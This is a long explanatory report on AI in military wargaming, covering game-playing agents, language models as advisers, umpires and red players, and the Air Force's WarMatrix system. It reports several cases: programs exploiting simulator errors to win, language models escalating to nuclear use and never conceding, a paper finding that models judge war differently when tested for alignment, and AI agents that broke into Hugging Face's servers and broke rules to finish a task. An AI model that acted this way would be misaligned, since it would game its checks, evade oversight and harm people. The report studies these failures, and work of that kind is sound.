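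Programs can also succeed when the number of options is huge. They have reached championship level at the video game StarCraft II, which offers at least 10⁸ possible actions at a time. The obstacle in 2020 was cost, because a defence ministry could not afford such training for each new scenario. Goodman and colleagues estimated that a single training run of AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, cost more than $250,000, and that the StarCraft work cost several million dollars including staff.

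### What Go leaves out

Go players see the whole board, but in most wargames each side sees only its own units and the enemy forces within sight, so a program has to allow for everything the enemy might have out of view. Computer games still usually give the commander more information than a real one would get. Goodman and colleagues note that the player sees at once whatever any unit sees, while a real commander waits for reports. A company under fire might send only a rough guess at the size of the enemy force.

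Chance gives every move more possible outcomes. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a camouflaged tank column that one side spots early in about 5 per cent of games, and the early sighting changes the whole battle. People who play three games have about a 14 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. If a computer plays both sides in a thousand games, it will happen about 50 times, which is an advantage of simulation.

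Go also begins from the same empty board every time, and its rules and objective never change. A sponsor brings a new map, new forces and a new question to each wargame, and may care about casualties, time and an ally's reaction at once. Players in a staff game can also do things that nobody wrote down beforehand, such as blowing up the bridge in the river crossing. A program with seven options per unit could do that only if somebody added it as an eighth.

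| | Go | Atlatl, as Black used it | Staff wargame with an umpire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in a turn | At most 361 | 7 for each unit | Whatever the players propose |
| Hidden information | None | None | Usually a great deal |
| Chance in combat | None | None | Usually |
| Starting position | Always the same | Random, or drawn from a fixed set | New for each question |
| Goal | Fixed | A points score | Set by the sponsor, and open to argument |

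Atlatl is therefore much closer to Go than to a staff wargame. The programs that struggled in it could see every enemy unit and never had to deal with chance.

### Black and Darken's attempt to scale up

In a paper for a NATO symposium, Black and Darken (2024) complained that "little progress has been made" in how the American services run wargames since Robert Work's call for change in 2015, although the need to modernise had long been evident. Black and Christian Darken, the computer scientist who supervised the dissertation, were not neutral, because they wanted more investment in their own field. But they also acknowledged in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024) that no AI had yet been shown to outperform people generally at wargaming.

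Black and Darken planned to divide the decisions as an army does. A program called the commander would set broad aims, several managers would turn these into areas to seize, and an operator would move each unit. The higher levels would use a coarse map and the lower ones a detailed map of their surroundings. They hoped this would let them scale up to scenarios of almost any size. Black tested the parts separately before combining them.

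The first part was a simpler view of the map. Black centred the map on the unit about to move, kept full detail for two hexagons in every direction, and summarised everything farther away in a ring of 24 numbers, one for each direction, with distant units counting for less. The ring did not distinguish one strong enemy from two weak ones in the same direction, but it kept the network's input the same size on any map. The table gives average scores over 100,000 games against Pass-Agg, in which the number of units on each side was no greater than the map's width in hexagons.

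| Map size | Learned, simplified view | Learned, whole map | Pass-Agg against itself | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 | −340 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 | −629 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | −654 | 125 | −724 |
| 8 × 8 | −395 | −886 | 131 | −948 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 | −1,365 |

The program with the simplified view did better on every map than the one that saw everything, and it beat the script on maps up to 5 × 5. The script did better on maps of 6 × 6 and larger, although no side had more than six units on the 6 × 6 map. On the largest map, the program that saw everything played hardly better than one that moved at random.

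For the second part, Black combined eight programs, four of them scripts and four learned. A separate network for each program predicted the final score if that program played the rest of the game, and the unit followed the program with the highest prediction. On a 5 × 5 map, this combination averaged 131 points, 62.6 per cent more than the 80 points of the best single program, a script. Choosing among the four scripts alone gave 94. Adding two learned programs raised this to 125, even though both did worse than any of the scripts when they played alone, so they were evidently useful in particular situations. Adding the other two learned programs, both specialists, made no statistically significant further difference.

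The third part put learned managers in charge of scripted units. Each manager sent a group of three units to one of 49 areas, and a script controlled the units as they fought. Nine units with seven options each have 7⁹ combinations, or about 40 million, while three managers choosing among 49 areas have 49³, or 117,649. On a 10 × 10 map, this arrangement averaged 490 points, compared with −1 for the script alone and −603 for learned units without a manager.

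That is the most impressive of Black's results, but it came from easier conditions. Each manager was trained and tested on the same ten starting positions. Black could not get the method to work with unlimited random positions, though the managers were still improving when training stopped. A program that trains on the same ten battles thousands of times may learn those battles but little about fighting in general. Goodman and colleagues describe the same problem in Pac-Man, where a program can memorise the route through one level and then fail on the next.

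When Black combined everything on a 20 × 20 map, with nine to 27 units a side and random starting positions, the full system averaged −949 points. Pass-Agg averaged 94 against itself. A version with simple town-seizing scripts at all three levels averaged −9, so the chain of command lowered the score somewhat on its own, and the learned parts lowered it much more. Black suspected that the levels worked against each other and that training had not covered enough kinds of battle. Black also had not retuned the parts after combining them.

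These results suggest that in 2024 a military service that wanted a computer opponent for a new scenario would have done better with a short script than with a learned one. People who think the delay in adopting AI was reasonable can cite this. Critics can answer that the results came from one officer's doctoral project with a limited computing budget, and that a ministry that had taken its own announcements seriously would have tried much harder.

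All of Black's main comparisons also used Pass-Agg as the enemy, including the games that trained the score predictors. A high score may show only that a program has found that script's weaknesses. Games against people would be a better test. In October 2026, *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) listed a Marine Corps tournament that set human players against AI.

### What Britain expected in 2020, and what followed

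Dstl asked Goodman and colleagues how ready game-playing AI was for military use. It hoped for programs that could find better tactics for existing equipment and suggest uses for equipment it was thinking of buying. The study mainly covered games in which a computer calculates the results of combat. It excluded most of the very large games that test a whole force, because people run those mainly without computers.

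The study was fairly optimistic within those limits. It found that computer wargames had more in common with StarCraft and the team video game Dota 2 than with Go, and that several techniques could carry over. One was to let a program choose among ready-made scripts such as "take cover" or "seek high ground", which speeds up learning by orders of magnitude but makes the program somewhat less flexible. Black's managers, which gave orders to scripted units, later showed that the idea could work, at least for a few starting positions.

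Another technique needs no training. Before each move, the program copies the current game, plays out many possible continuations and chooses the move that does best on average. This requires a fast simulator that can be copied in the middle of a game. Goodman and colleagues found that no existing software framework gave wargame AI enough support, and recommended building one. They regarded explanations of a program's decisions as desirable but not essential. A lack of explanations is easier to accept when the program plays red in a training game than when its results help to decide a purchase.

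The study treated hidden information and the cost of training as serious obstacles. Since then, researchers have made great progress on both in Stratego, a board wargame. Each player has 40 pieces, and the opponent cannot see what a piece is until it fights. A player can lay out the pieces in about 10³³ ways. Earlier projects had spent millions of dollars on the game without matching the best human players. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that reached a far higher level than any human for a few thousand dollars.

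Their program, Ataraxos, learned by playing against itself. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) attributes its success largely to a second neural network, which estimates what the hidden pieces are. The program generates several likely layouts of the enemy's pieces, tests possible moves against them and chooses a move based on the results. The researchers also let early games change the strategy a lot and later games only a little. Otherwise a program that plays itself can keep cycling through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always switches to whatever beats the last move.

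InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that the Stratego program Ataraxos played 163 million practice games, while DeepNash, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2022, played about 34 times as many. The main training took one week on 16 graphics processors. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of its 40 games against players who challenged it.

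It also played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. According to the game archive published by the Ataraxos team, the program used a fixed strategy, so Niemeijer had three weeks to find weaknesses and exploit them in later games. A strong player with that opportunity is a much harder test than a script that always fights the same way.

Ataraxos is a reason to give Black's failures less weight. Expensive projects had failed at Stratego before Ataraxos succeeded with better methods and less money, and the same could happen in combat simulations. MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* raises the possibility that the work could help with real decisions that involve hidden information. But Stratego has fixed rules, and a player wins by capturing the flag. Players also move one piece a turn,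 so the game does not test the coordination of 20 units at once.

Ataraxos also had a simulator that could play millions of moves a second, and completed about 270 practice games a second. JWARS, the Pentagon's cancelled campaign model, took a few hours to simulate one 90-day war. At three hours a war, a program learning on a single copy of JWARS would fight about 3,000 wars in a year. Military simulators can be much faster, but usually because they leave things out.

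### Winning in a simulation that is wrong

No combat simulation copies war perfectly, whereas the Stratego simulator copies Stratego perfectly because the rules are the whole game. A program that searches for the highest score in a combat simulation will tend to find the places where success is easier than it would be in war.

Suppose a program compares 1,000 tactics, each of which would really succeed 44 per cent of the time. The simulator misjudges each tactic by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the tactic that comes out best will appear to succeed about 60 per cent of the time, because the program picks the one with the largest error in its favour. If it compares a million tactics, the best will appear to succeed about 68 per cent of the time. A staff that uses the same simulator to compare three courses of action will overrate the winner by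 only about 4 points.

Simulating each battle more times would not remove these errors. A program that searches more widely than a human staff therefore needs a more accurate simulator. This is an argument against treating validation as an obstacle to using AI, as Hegseth's memo comes close to doing.

Some errors in a simulation would shape everything a program learned from it. A program trained under Lanchester's square law would learn that massing forces is the key to victory, while one trained under the linear law would find no benefit in massing. Either result might look like a finding about war, but it would follow from the programmer's choice of equation. A program trained on the Naval War College's 1936 rules could likewise have learned to hold its cruisers at ranges that Japan's Type 93 torpedoes could easily reach.

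People exploit rules too, as Prussian officers did with their casualty tables. An umpire could see what the officers were doing and overrule them, but a program that plays 270 games a second is too fast for a person to umpire.

The best argument for learning programs is that they may find things people would miss. Black and Darken cite the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. A program doesn't have the habits officers form over twenty years in one army, so it might attack in a way they would never consider. But a high score can come from either a brilliant new tactic or an error in the simulator, and the score alone may not show which.

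Analysts can go some way towards telling them apart by watching the winning battles, changing the doubtful assumptions to see whether the tactic still works, or asking human players to beat it. They can also try the tactic in a second simulator. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the tactic that seemed to succeed 60 per cent of the time will fall back to about 44 per cent on average. This check fails if the simulators share data or if analysts have adjusted one to match the other, as they did when the Joint Staff adopted RAND's system.

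Even a tactic that turns out to be an error is useful, because it shows the analysts what to repair. Black and Darken regard winning games as only the first step towards showing that planners can learn anything useful from AI. Showing this is easier for some kinds of fighting than for others. Engineers can measure a radar's range or the fuel an aircraft burns in a turn, and correct a simulated air battle to match. They have no comparable way to measure when a battalion will give up or whether an ally will open its ports, so a program's victory in a simulated campaign that depends on such things is much weaker evidence.

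## What can language models do in a wargame, and can they stand in for people?

The programs that learned to play Atlatl and Stratego choose from fixed lists of moves. A language model isn't limited to such a list, so a red commander can type "blow the bridge when you see blue troops" and get back a ruling, a counter-move or a paragraph for the final report.

A staff that uses a language model in a wargame may have given it any of five jobs. In the river crossing, they would look like this:

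| Job | In the river crossing | Does it have to imitate people? | How staff can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the scenario | Writes the background, the orders and the news that players receive | No | An officer reads the draft before the game |
| Advising a player | Warns blue that it has no bridging equipment nearby | No | The player can question or ignore the advice |
| Playing a side | Decides when red blows the bridge | Yes, if red represents real commanders | People play the same game |
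| Adjudicating | Rules on whether infantry can hold the far bank without tanks | No, but it has to judge what would happen in a war | Staff repeat the ruling and compare it with an expert's |
| Searching and summarising records | Finds every turn on which a player mentioned the bridge | No | An analyst compares the summary with the recording |

Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these jobs than in others. An officer will probably notice a bridge in the wrong place on a draft map. But if a model plays the red side in 200 games overnight, nobody may ever read the turn in which it sent tanks across a river that had no bridge.

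### Drafting, advising and keeping records

Language models have made the most progress with the paperwork of wargaming. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an essay by a wargaming practitioner, reports that models can draft a scenario, write the news items that players receive during a game, record what players say and produce a first version of the report. Most of this was at the demonstration stage about a year earlier, but the essay calls it "pretty normal" now for people who have put in the time. This is one enthusiast's experience, but the claims are modest and easy for other practitioners to test.

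Better note-taking could improve the findings as well as save time, because sponsors need to know why players acted as they did. According to the same essay, organisers often dropped the data collection plan first.

Turn Zero's follow-up, *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), lists the work that remains for people. One job is finding out what the sponsor needs to know. This is usually not what the sponsor asks at the first meeting, and it tends to come out later, once the sponsor trusts the designer. The general in the river crossing might ask whether the plan will work when the real worry is a rival's plan to go round by the north. People also have to decide what to leave out of the game, notice when a player has stopped taking part, and tell a senior officer an unwelcome result.

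Using an AI adviser in a wargame affects the game. If the sponsor wants to know how brigade commanders think, a model that gives all of them the same list of options will make them look more alike than they are. The case for including an adviser is stronger if real headquarters will have the same software. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, want AI systems in wargames because they expect such systems to inform real national security decisions. They think planners should find out how people and software perform together in a crisis.

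Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at CSIS, told Defense News that using AI to design and run games is a great idea if staff document and evaluate what it does. But he feared "strategic analysis reduced to, 'Here is what an LLM [large language model] said'".

### One order through GenWar

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has combined several of these jobs in a system called GenWar. APL describes two main parts. GenWar TTX (tabletop exercise) gives players AI advisers and AI versions of adversary leaders. GenWar Sim connects players to the AFSIM simulation framework.

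AFSIM normally requires a specialist analyst to write down how each aircraft or ship should behave, turn this into code, run it and study the output. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes how the laboratory replaced the analyst with a language model. Its test scenario had two blue players and one red, and each could be a person or a model. The team got a new scenario running in less than two weeks, and hopes to cut the cycle of planning and running a game from months to a few days.

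Suppose a blue player types an invented order: "Keep red's bombers away from our tanker aircraft." GenWar Sim would handle it in four steps:

1. A language model turns the sentence into structured commands, such as which four fighters go, where they patrol and when they may fire. The system stores these in a database.
2. Code that the laboratory has added to AFSIM reads the database and carries out the commands, so no analyst has to type them in.
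3. AFSIM calculates the result from its models of aircraft, radars and missiles. Say the fighters detect six bombers at 150 kilometres and shoot down four, and the other two reach the tanker.
4. A language model reports this in ordinary language, and the player can ask why two bombers got through.

The system logs every step. If an expert objects that the fighters could not have stayed in the air that long, the players can go back a turn and try something else. Kelly Diaz, the lab's program manager, told Defense News that analysts can also use the log after the game to trace how players reached their decisions.

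The third step is the main advantage over a chatbot that makes up a plausible battle. AFSIM calculates whether the missile had the range, so the answer does not depend on which outcome a language model predicts. But the language model can still misinterpret the player's order. "Keep away" could mean warn the bombers, escort them or shoot them down. If the model chooses "shoot" when the player meant "warn", AFSIM will accurately simulate the wrong order.

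Research on a harder translation task suggests that such errors can be common and difficult to see. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined coded models of games and other situations, which language models had written from descriptions. Of the 135 game models, 134 passed a mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. In the games, the language models tended to add things the description did not support, such as an extra level of bidding. In more open situations, most left out things that belonged there.

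GenWar's task is easier, because AFSIM already contains the aircraft and the physics, and the language model only has to express an order. The 28 were also uncorrected first attempts. Still, the result shows that a simulation can run without any error message and simulate the wrong thing. A simple safeguard would be to show the player the structured order before AFSIM runs it. Johns Hopkins APL promises "traceable decision modeling" in *GenWar Sim*, but its descriptions of the system give no error rate for translating orders.

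AFSIM also doesn't determine whether the bomber crews would turn back after losing two aircraft, or whether a neighbouring country would close its airfields. A player has to decide these things, and in GenWar that player may be a language model. Kevin Mather, who leads the lab, said "We won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions", and described the results as "70% to 80% solutions" that help people learn faster. That is a reasonable standard for an early look at a problem. Edward White, who leads GenWar TTX, wants to go further by running hundreds of games in a few days and looking for patterns in the results. Those patterns will partly depend on how the AI leaders behave.

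### A language model as umpire

A model can also rule on results without a physics simulation. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how consistent such rulings are, using nine games of an exercise about AI agents that broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Players state the odds that an action will succeed, the adjudicator turns those odds into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds.

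Epstein kept the players' actions and the die rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator. Suppose a player claims a 50 per cent chance of success, which requires a roll of 11 or more, and rolls 12. The action succeeds. If the adjudicator thinks the player is too optimistic and raises the target to 13, the same roll fails.

The test used two language models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as umpires for 378 actions. When a model started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, ruling on the same actions a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes. When the model set the target alone, a second run changed 14 to 16 per cent. Switching models changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than repeating a run did, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. In this test, the choice between rules and free judgement, which Prussian officers argued over in the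 1870s, mattered more than the choice of model.

A sponsor who sees only the success rate can miss these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings was based on 15 rulings, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often that finding appeared.

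Epstein points out that consistent rulings can still be wrong. The Naval War College's 1936 torpedo rules, for example, gave the same wrong answer every time. The test also included no human umpires, who might have changed their minds just as often. Because the players followed a script, the test may understate how much changed rulings affect a real game. In a live game, one changed ruling on the first morning would alter every later decision.

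### The nuclear crisis games

The dispute about AI players began with studies in 2024. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarises one in which five language models played in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one trained without human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. This is some evidence that training changes how a model plays. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests in which escalation also varied by model and role. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

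The best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the enemy's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. It picked the action from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that side knew about the accident. The table shows how far the models escalated, as a share of the times each one played a side.

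| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In Payne's results, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games. Signalling includes alerts and demonstrations and does not require anyone to use a weapon. League and Dawson give the same percentage for games with tactical nuclear use, which the table neither confirms nor rules out. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the percentages for tactical use correspond to 12, 11 and 9 sides, or 32 out of 42. Since each game had two sides, at least 16 of the 21 games, or about three quarters, must have included tactical nuclear use, and the true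 number could be higher.

The bottom row of the table makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it should. Both of its strategic wars happened because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, which it did by the fourth turn of one game.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. In about 650 choices, no model took any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models chose was a return to the starting position, which they picked 45 times. Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear action, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 per cent of the time.

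Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's play a lot. It lost every open-ended game against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended play. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne warns that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. But a staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it too cautious.

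### Do the models escalate, or does the game?

League and Dawson simulated a similar crisis and got a different result. Two nuclear-armed states had a long-running border dispute, and AI players on both sides set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side, red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson gave red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the two sides fought a nuclear war.

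League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, rather than the models' dispositions, may cause the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had earlier attributed it to the models' training text, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version cannot settle this. If a game leads to nuclear use half the time, three runs in a row will still avoid it one time in eight. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also had neither set goals nor a menu, so they cannot tell which difference mattered.

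Both explanations can be true. A model might learn many ways to escalate in training but use them only when the game gives it something to win. Payne's games always produced a winner, and the instructions gave one of the two leaders a risk-tolerant style. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a study of pairs making decisions under risk, found that even a simple persona changed how much risk a model took. Some of the boldness in Payne's games may have come from the character descriptions.

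Details that should not affect a commander's judgement, such as the language of the prompt, can also change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) put nine models in the last round of an invented contest over a resource called oranium. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, so it could strike without fear of retaliation. The experimenters kept the history of the first nine rounds the same and changed only the language of the prompt. The paper also notes that several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but took part once the question became a move in an academic game. Results from such tests may be misleading, judging by the title of another paper, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

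Designers can adjust an AI player's behaviour by changing its prompt, which should be some comfort to people who want to use AI players. But this also makes the results easier to doubt, because a designer who rewrites a paragraph of the prompt could make red more cautious by accident, or do so because the sponsor would like a cautious red.

### What a comparison with people would have to show

Neither Payne's games nor League and Dawson's had human players, so neither can show that people would have acted differently. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with more than a hundred national security experts who had played the same wargame, about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not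 represent meaningful differences between opponents. The models in that study are now several generations old, so its numbers are weak evidence about current ones. Comparing models with people in the same game is still the right design, because it is the only way to find out whether a model plays as people do.

Even then, matching the average would not be enough. Suppose human players blow the bridge in half of all games, because cautious commanders blow it early and bold ones try to hold it for a counter-attack. A model that chooses at random would also blow it half the time, but the sponsor would learn nothing from it about what kind of commander to expect. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* found a real case of this. On average, the AI agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did. But in human pairs each person adjusted to the other, and the agents showed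 little sign of doing so. The agents' reports of their own responsibility also had little connection with how they had compromised, which matters for wargames because analysts rely on players' explanations of their moves. The paper recommends checking agents' behaviour decision by decision.

A model's skill at winning is separate from its ability to stand in for a person. *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning, set an AI agent built on a language model against demonstration opponents in 16 scenarios on a wargaming platform. By its published results, the agent won about 19 per cent of its games against the red opponent and 63 per cent against the blue one. Newer models would probably do better, but a model that won every game might be a worse stand-in for a real enemy. A staff preparing to fight a slow and cautious general learns more from an opponent who plays that way, as the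 German army did when Ulrich Liss played Gamelin in 1940.

That example also weakens the case for human players, because few staffs have someone like Liss. Most red players are officers from the same army as blue, guessing how a foreign commander thinks. League and Dawson list other problems with human players: their backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, their mood and tiredness vary from day to day, and being in a game makes them more willing to act than they would be in reality. Organisers can usually run only one or two games with one group of players, so they cannot tell whether an unusual result came from the players or the plan. A fair test would measure whether a model resembles the enemy more closely than the officer who would otherwise play red does.

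Models can play far more games than people can, which helps with some of these problems. Turn Zero suggests running a scenario thousands of times before the human game, with different starting conditions and enemy actions, to see the range of outcomes. The designer could then use the officers' three days for the most uncertain part of the plan. This works even if the models are mediocre players, because people still make the decisions that the sponsor reads about.

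Treating the thousand games as evidence of what an enemy would do is riskier. A thousand games played by one model are closer to one officer's opinion repeated a thousand times than to the opinions of a thousand officers. If real leaders would offer a concession in 40 per cent of crises and the model never does, running more games will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay for the defence website War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study how people think, so a game with no people in it can only show how the models behave. NATO's practitioners make the same distinction when they class such games as analysis. The objection is strongest when the sponsor wants to learn about the players themselves, for example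 whether American officers would obey a risky order. It is weaker for the red team, which plays the enemy, because its human players are not real enemy commanders either.

### Grudges, forgetfulness and the idea of victory

Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever handle a matrix game as an expert does. In a matrix game, such as the strategic communications game that Odum describes, players argue about what their actions achieve. Cohen's main reason for doubt is that people are odd, and their oddness helps make a wargame resemble a war.

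Human players arrive with grudges against the facilitator and preferences for other players. They also forget things, and researchers don't know enough about what people forget in a game to imitate it. A model can draw on more information than the best-informed official, and Cohen considers this a drawback because real leaders decide without that information. Cohen also thinks people's idea of victory involves balancing their own interests against survival and a need for stability, whereas a model optimises for the goal it is given.

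Only some of this oddness would help a sponsor. If a brigade's own staff plays the river crossing, a feud between two of its officers is useful information, because they will bring it to a real war. If one of those officers is playing a red general, the sponsor learns nothing about red from the feud. Cohen does not separate these cases, and the argument is much stronger for the first.

Designers can imitate some human limits. In Payne's simulation, the models gradually forgot earlier turns but remembered serious betrayals. This rebuts the claim that models cannot forget, but not Cohen's narrower point, since nobody has shown that people forget in this way during a crisis. Designers can also withhold information about a scenario from a model, though they cannot easily remove the military history it learned in training.

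League and Dawson's third game, which turned nuclear once red had an objective, supports Cohen's point about victory. A human player with the same instructions might have asked what the disputed land would be worth after nuclear weapons had been used. However, no human played that version, and people in games also take risks that they would avoid if real lives were at stake.

Cohen also doubts that a model would keep a game's secrets, and cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that models will break rules to finish a task. A staff can reduce this risk by running the model on a closed network with access only to what its role requires, though the break-in is a good reason to test those barriers first.

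The word "ever" is the weakest part of the essay, because Cohen's reasons and experience, without measurements, are not enough to support a forecast about all future models. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and took nearly the opposite position, that AI systems are rapidly approaching human experts at strategic planning and will one day surpass them. Both could be right, since a model might plan better than any general but still imitate generals poorly.

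### The demand for a safety case

Despite the models' rapid progress, Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin, who both worked on that review, argue in *Position* (2026) that no wargame that uses a language model should inform planning, doctrine, policy or a response to a crisis without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if somebody outside the project can check the evidence. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways.

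Their concern is that in an open-ended game, the model's words can determine both what a side attempts and what then happens. They name five ways for such games to fail, which the river crossing can illustrate:

- Decision laundering: the general has already decided to cross, runs the game until the plan succeeds, and presents the result as the finding of a neutral machine.
- Adjudication opacity: the model rules that the infantry hold the far bank, and nobody can find out which assumption led to the ruling.
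- Role collapse: one model advises blue, plays red and acts as umpire, so roles that should check one another share the same blind spots.
- Escalation through adjudication: red orders a warning shot, the model describes it as an attack that kills twenty soldiers, and blue responds to an escalation that red never ordered.
- Failure of strategic imagination: the model tries the river and the northern route in hundreds of variations but never thinks of blowing the bridge, and the staff assume they have covered every possibility.

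Riedl and Matlin think ordinary benchmarks cannot rule out these problems. A benchmark might show that a model knows the rules of combat, but not that a staff will interpret its rulings sensibly. They think the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test AI agents that might influence real decisions. Even good results in such a test would not amount to a safety case for using the agent.

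Such failures also happened before computers. The Russian general staff held its Kiev game of 1914 mainly to win over doubtful commanders, which was decision laundering with human players. Armed forces have never required a safety case for games like that. If they required one only for AI, a sponsor could reject a model that is more consistent than the umpire it would replace.

There are still reasons to hold models to a higher standard than human umpires. Players can question a human umpire informally. A fault in a model can affect every game in a set of thousands, while an umpire's mistake affects only one. Readers may also trust a computer's result more than the same opinion from an officer.

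Riedl and Matlin's rule covers every wargame that uses a language model, even one that only uses it to type up notes. A requirement that varied with the model's job would be easier to meet. For a note-taker, an analyst could check a sample of the summaries against the recordings. For an umpire, the provider could repeat the rulings, as Epstein did, and report how many changed. For a system like GenWar Sim, the provider would need to report how often it misread an order. Evidence would be hardest to collect for a model that plays red, because the provider would need people to play the same game often enough for a comparison, and a shortage of such people is one of the main reasons for using a model.

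## Who uses AI in wargames at the end of 2026, and for what?

The US Air Force has gone further in using AI in wargames than any other service whose work is public. In March 2026 it ran a two-week game for its leaders on WarMatrix, a system that joins language models to AFSIM and other existing simulations. Most other known uses are experiments, and none is known to be routine. Some officers may already draft every scenario with a language model, but nobody counts such uses.

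### The parts of WarMatrix

In January 2026 Thomas Lawhead, an Air Force official who works on strategy and requirements, described how the service had run its wargames for decades (Heckmann, *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*, 2026). Staff spent six months to a year working out each side's forces, their supplies and the method of adjudication. After each move, "a bunch of dudes and dudettes" sat around a table and decided who had won. The game could last for weeks and produced a single result. Lawhead called this a "Monte Carlo of one", after the method in which analysts run a simulation many times with different random numbers to see the spread of results.

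Lawhead wanted WarMatrix to shorten the preparation, calculate the results and let players try variations during the game. The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a set of briefing slides from August 2026, shows four main parts:

- WarEngine is the screen on which people plan and play.
- SPySE starts the simulations, coordinates them and passes data between them.
- MAGE, the Multi-Agent Generative Engine, uses language models for research, planning and analysis.
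- COA Gen uses game theory and reinforcement learning to generate courses of action.

Only MAGE and COA Gen are AI, and the slides still list AI-generated courses of action as a line of development. WarEngine and SPySE could run a game without them. The slides also show connections to AFSIM, to the Maven targeting system and to JICM, the campaign model that RAND developed from its automated players of the 1980s. WarMatrix is therefore mostly a way of using older tools together.

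The first version came with a database of 22,000 platforms, such as aircraft and ships, and 1.2 million items of data. A planner sets out the forces and can type what a commander wants in ordinary language. The system checks whether the plan is physically possible, which should catch mistakes such as sending bombers to a port beyond their range before the move begins. AFSIM then calculates the fighting, and the system logs events so that analysts can trace them afterwards.

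### The GE 26 game

The Air Force first used WarMatrix in the GE 26 Benchmark Wargame, which ended on 27 March 2026 in Alexandria, Virginia. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part, including leaders from Pacific Air Forces, planners from other services and allied countries, and technical experts. They completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of war.

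Findings from the game on future concepts, capabilities and force design went to the Secretary of the Air Force and the service's chief of staff. That puts WarMatrix on the fourth level of uptake, use in a game that informs decisions. The evidence comes from the service's own public affairs office, which names no decision that changed as a result. C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026) also describes the event as the system's move into operational use, but it relies on the same announcement.

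The Air Force also called GE 26 an initial test of how WarMatrix should operate, and used it to evaluate other tools that might be added later. Testing software during a wargame saves money and exposes the software to real users, but a fault in an untried system could affect findings that go to the head of the service. The game therefore needed staff who could spot such faults.

### What AFSIM did and what AI did

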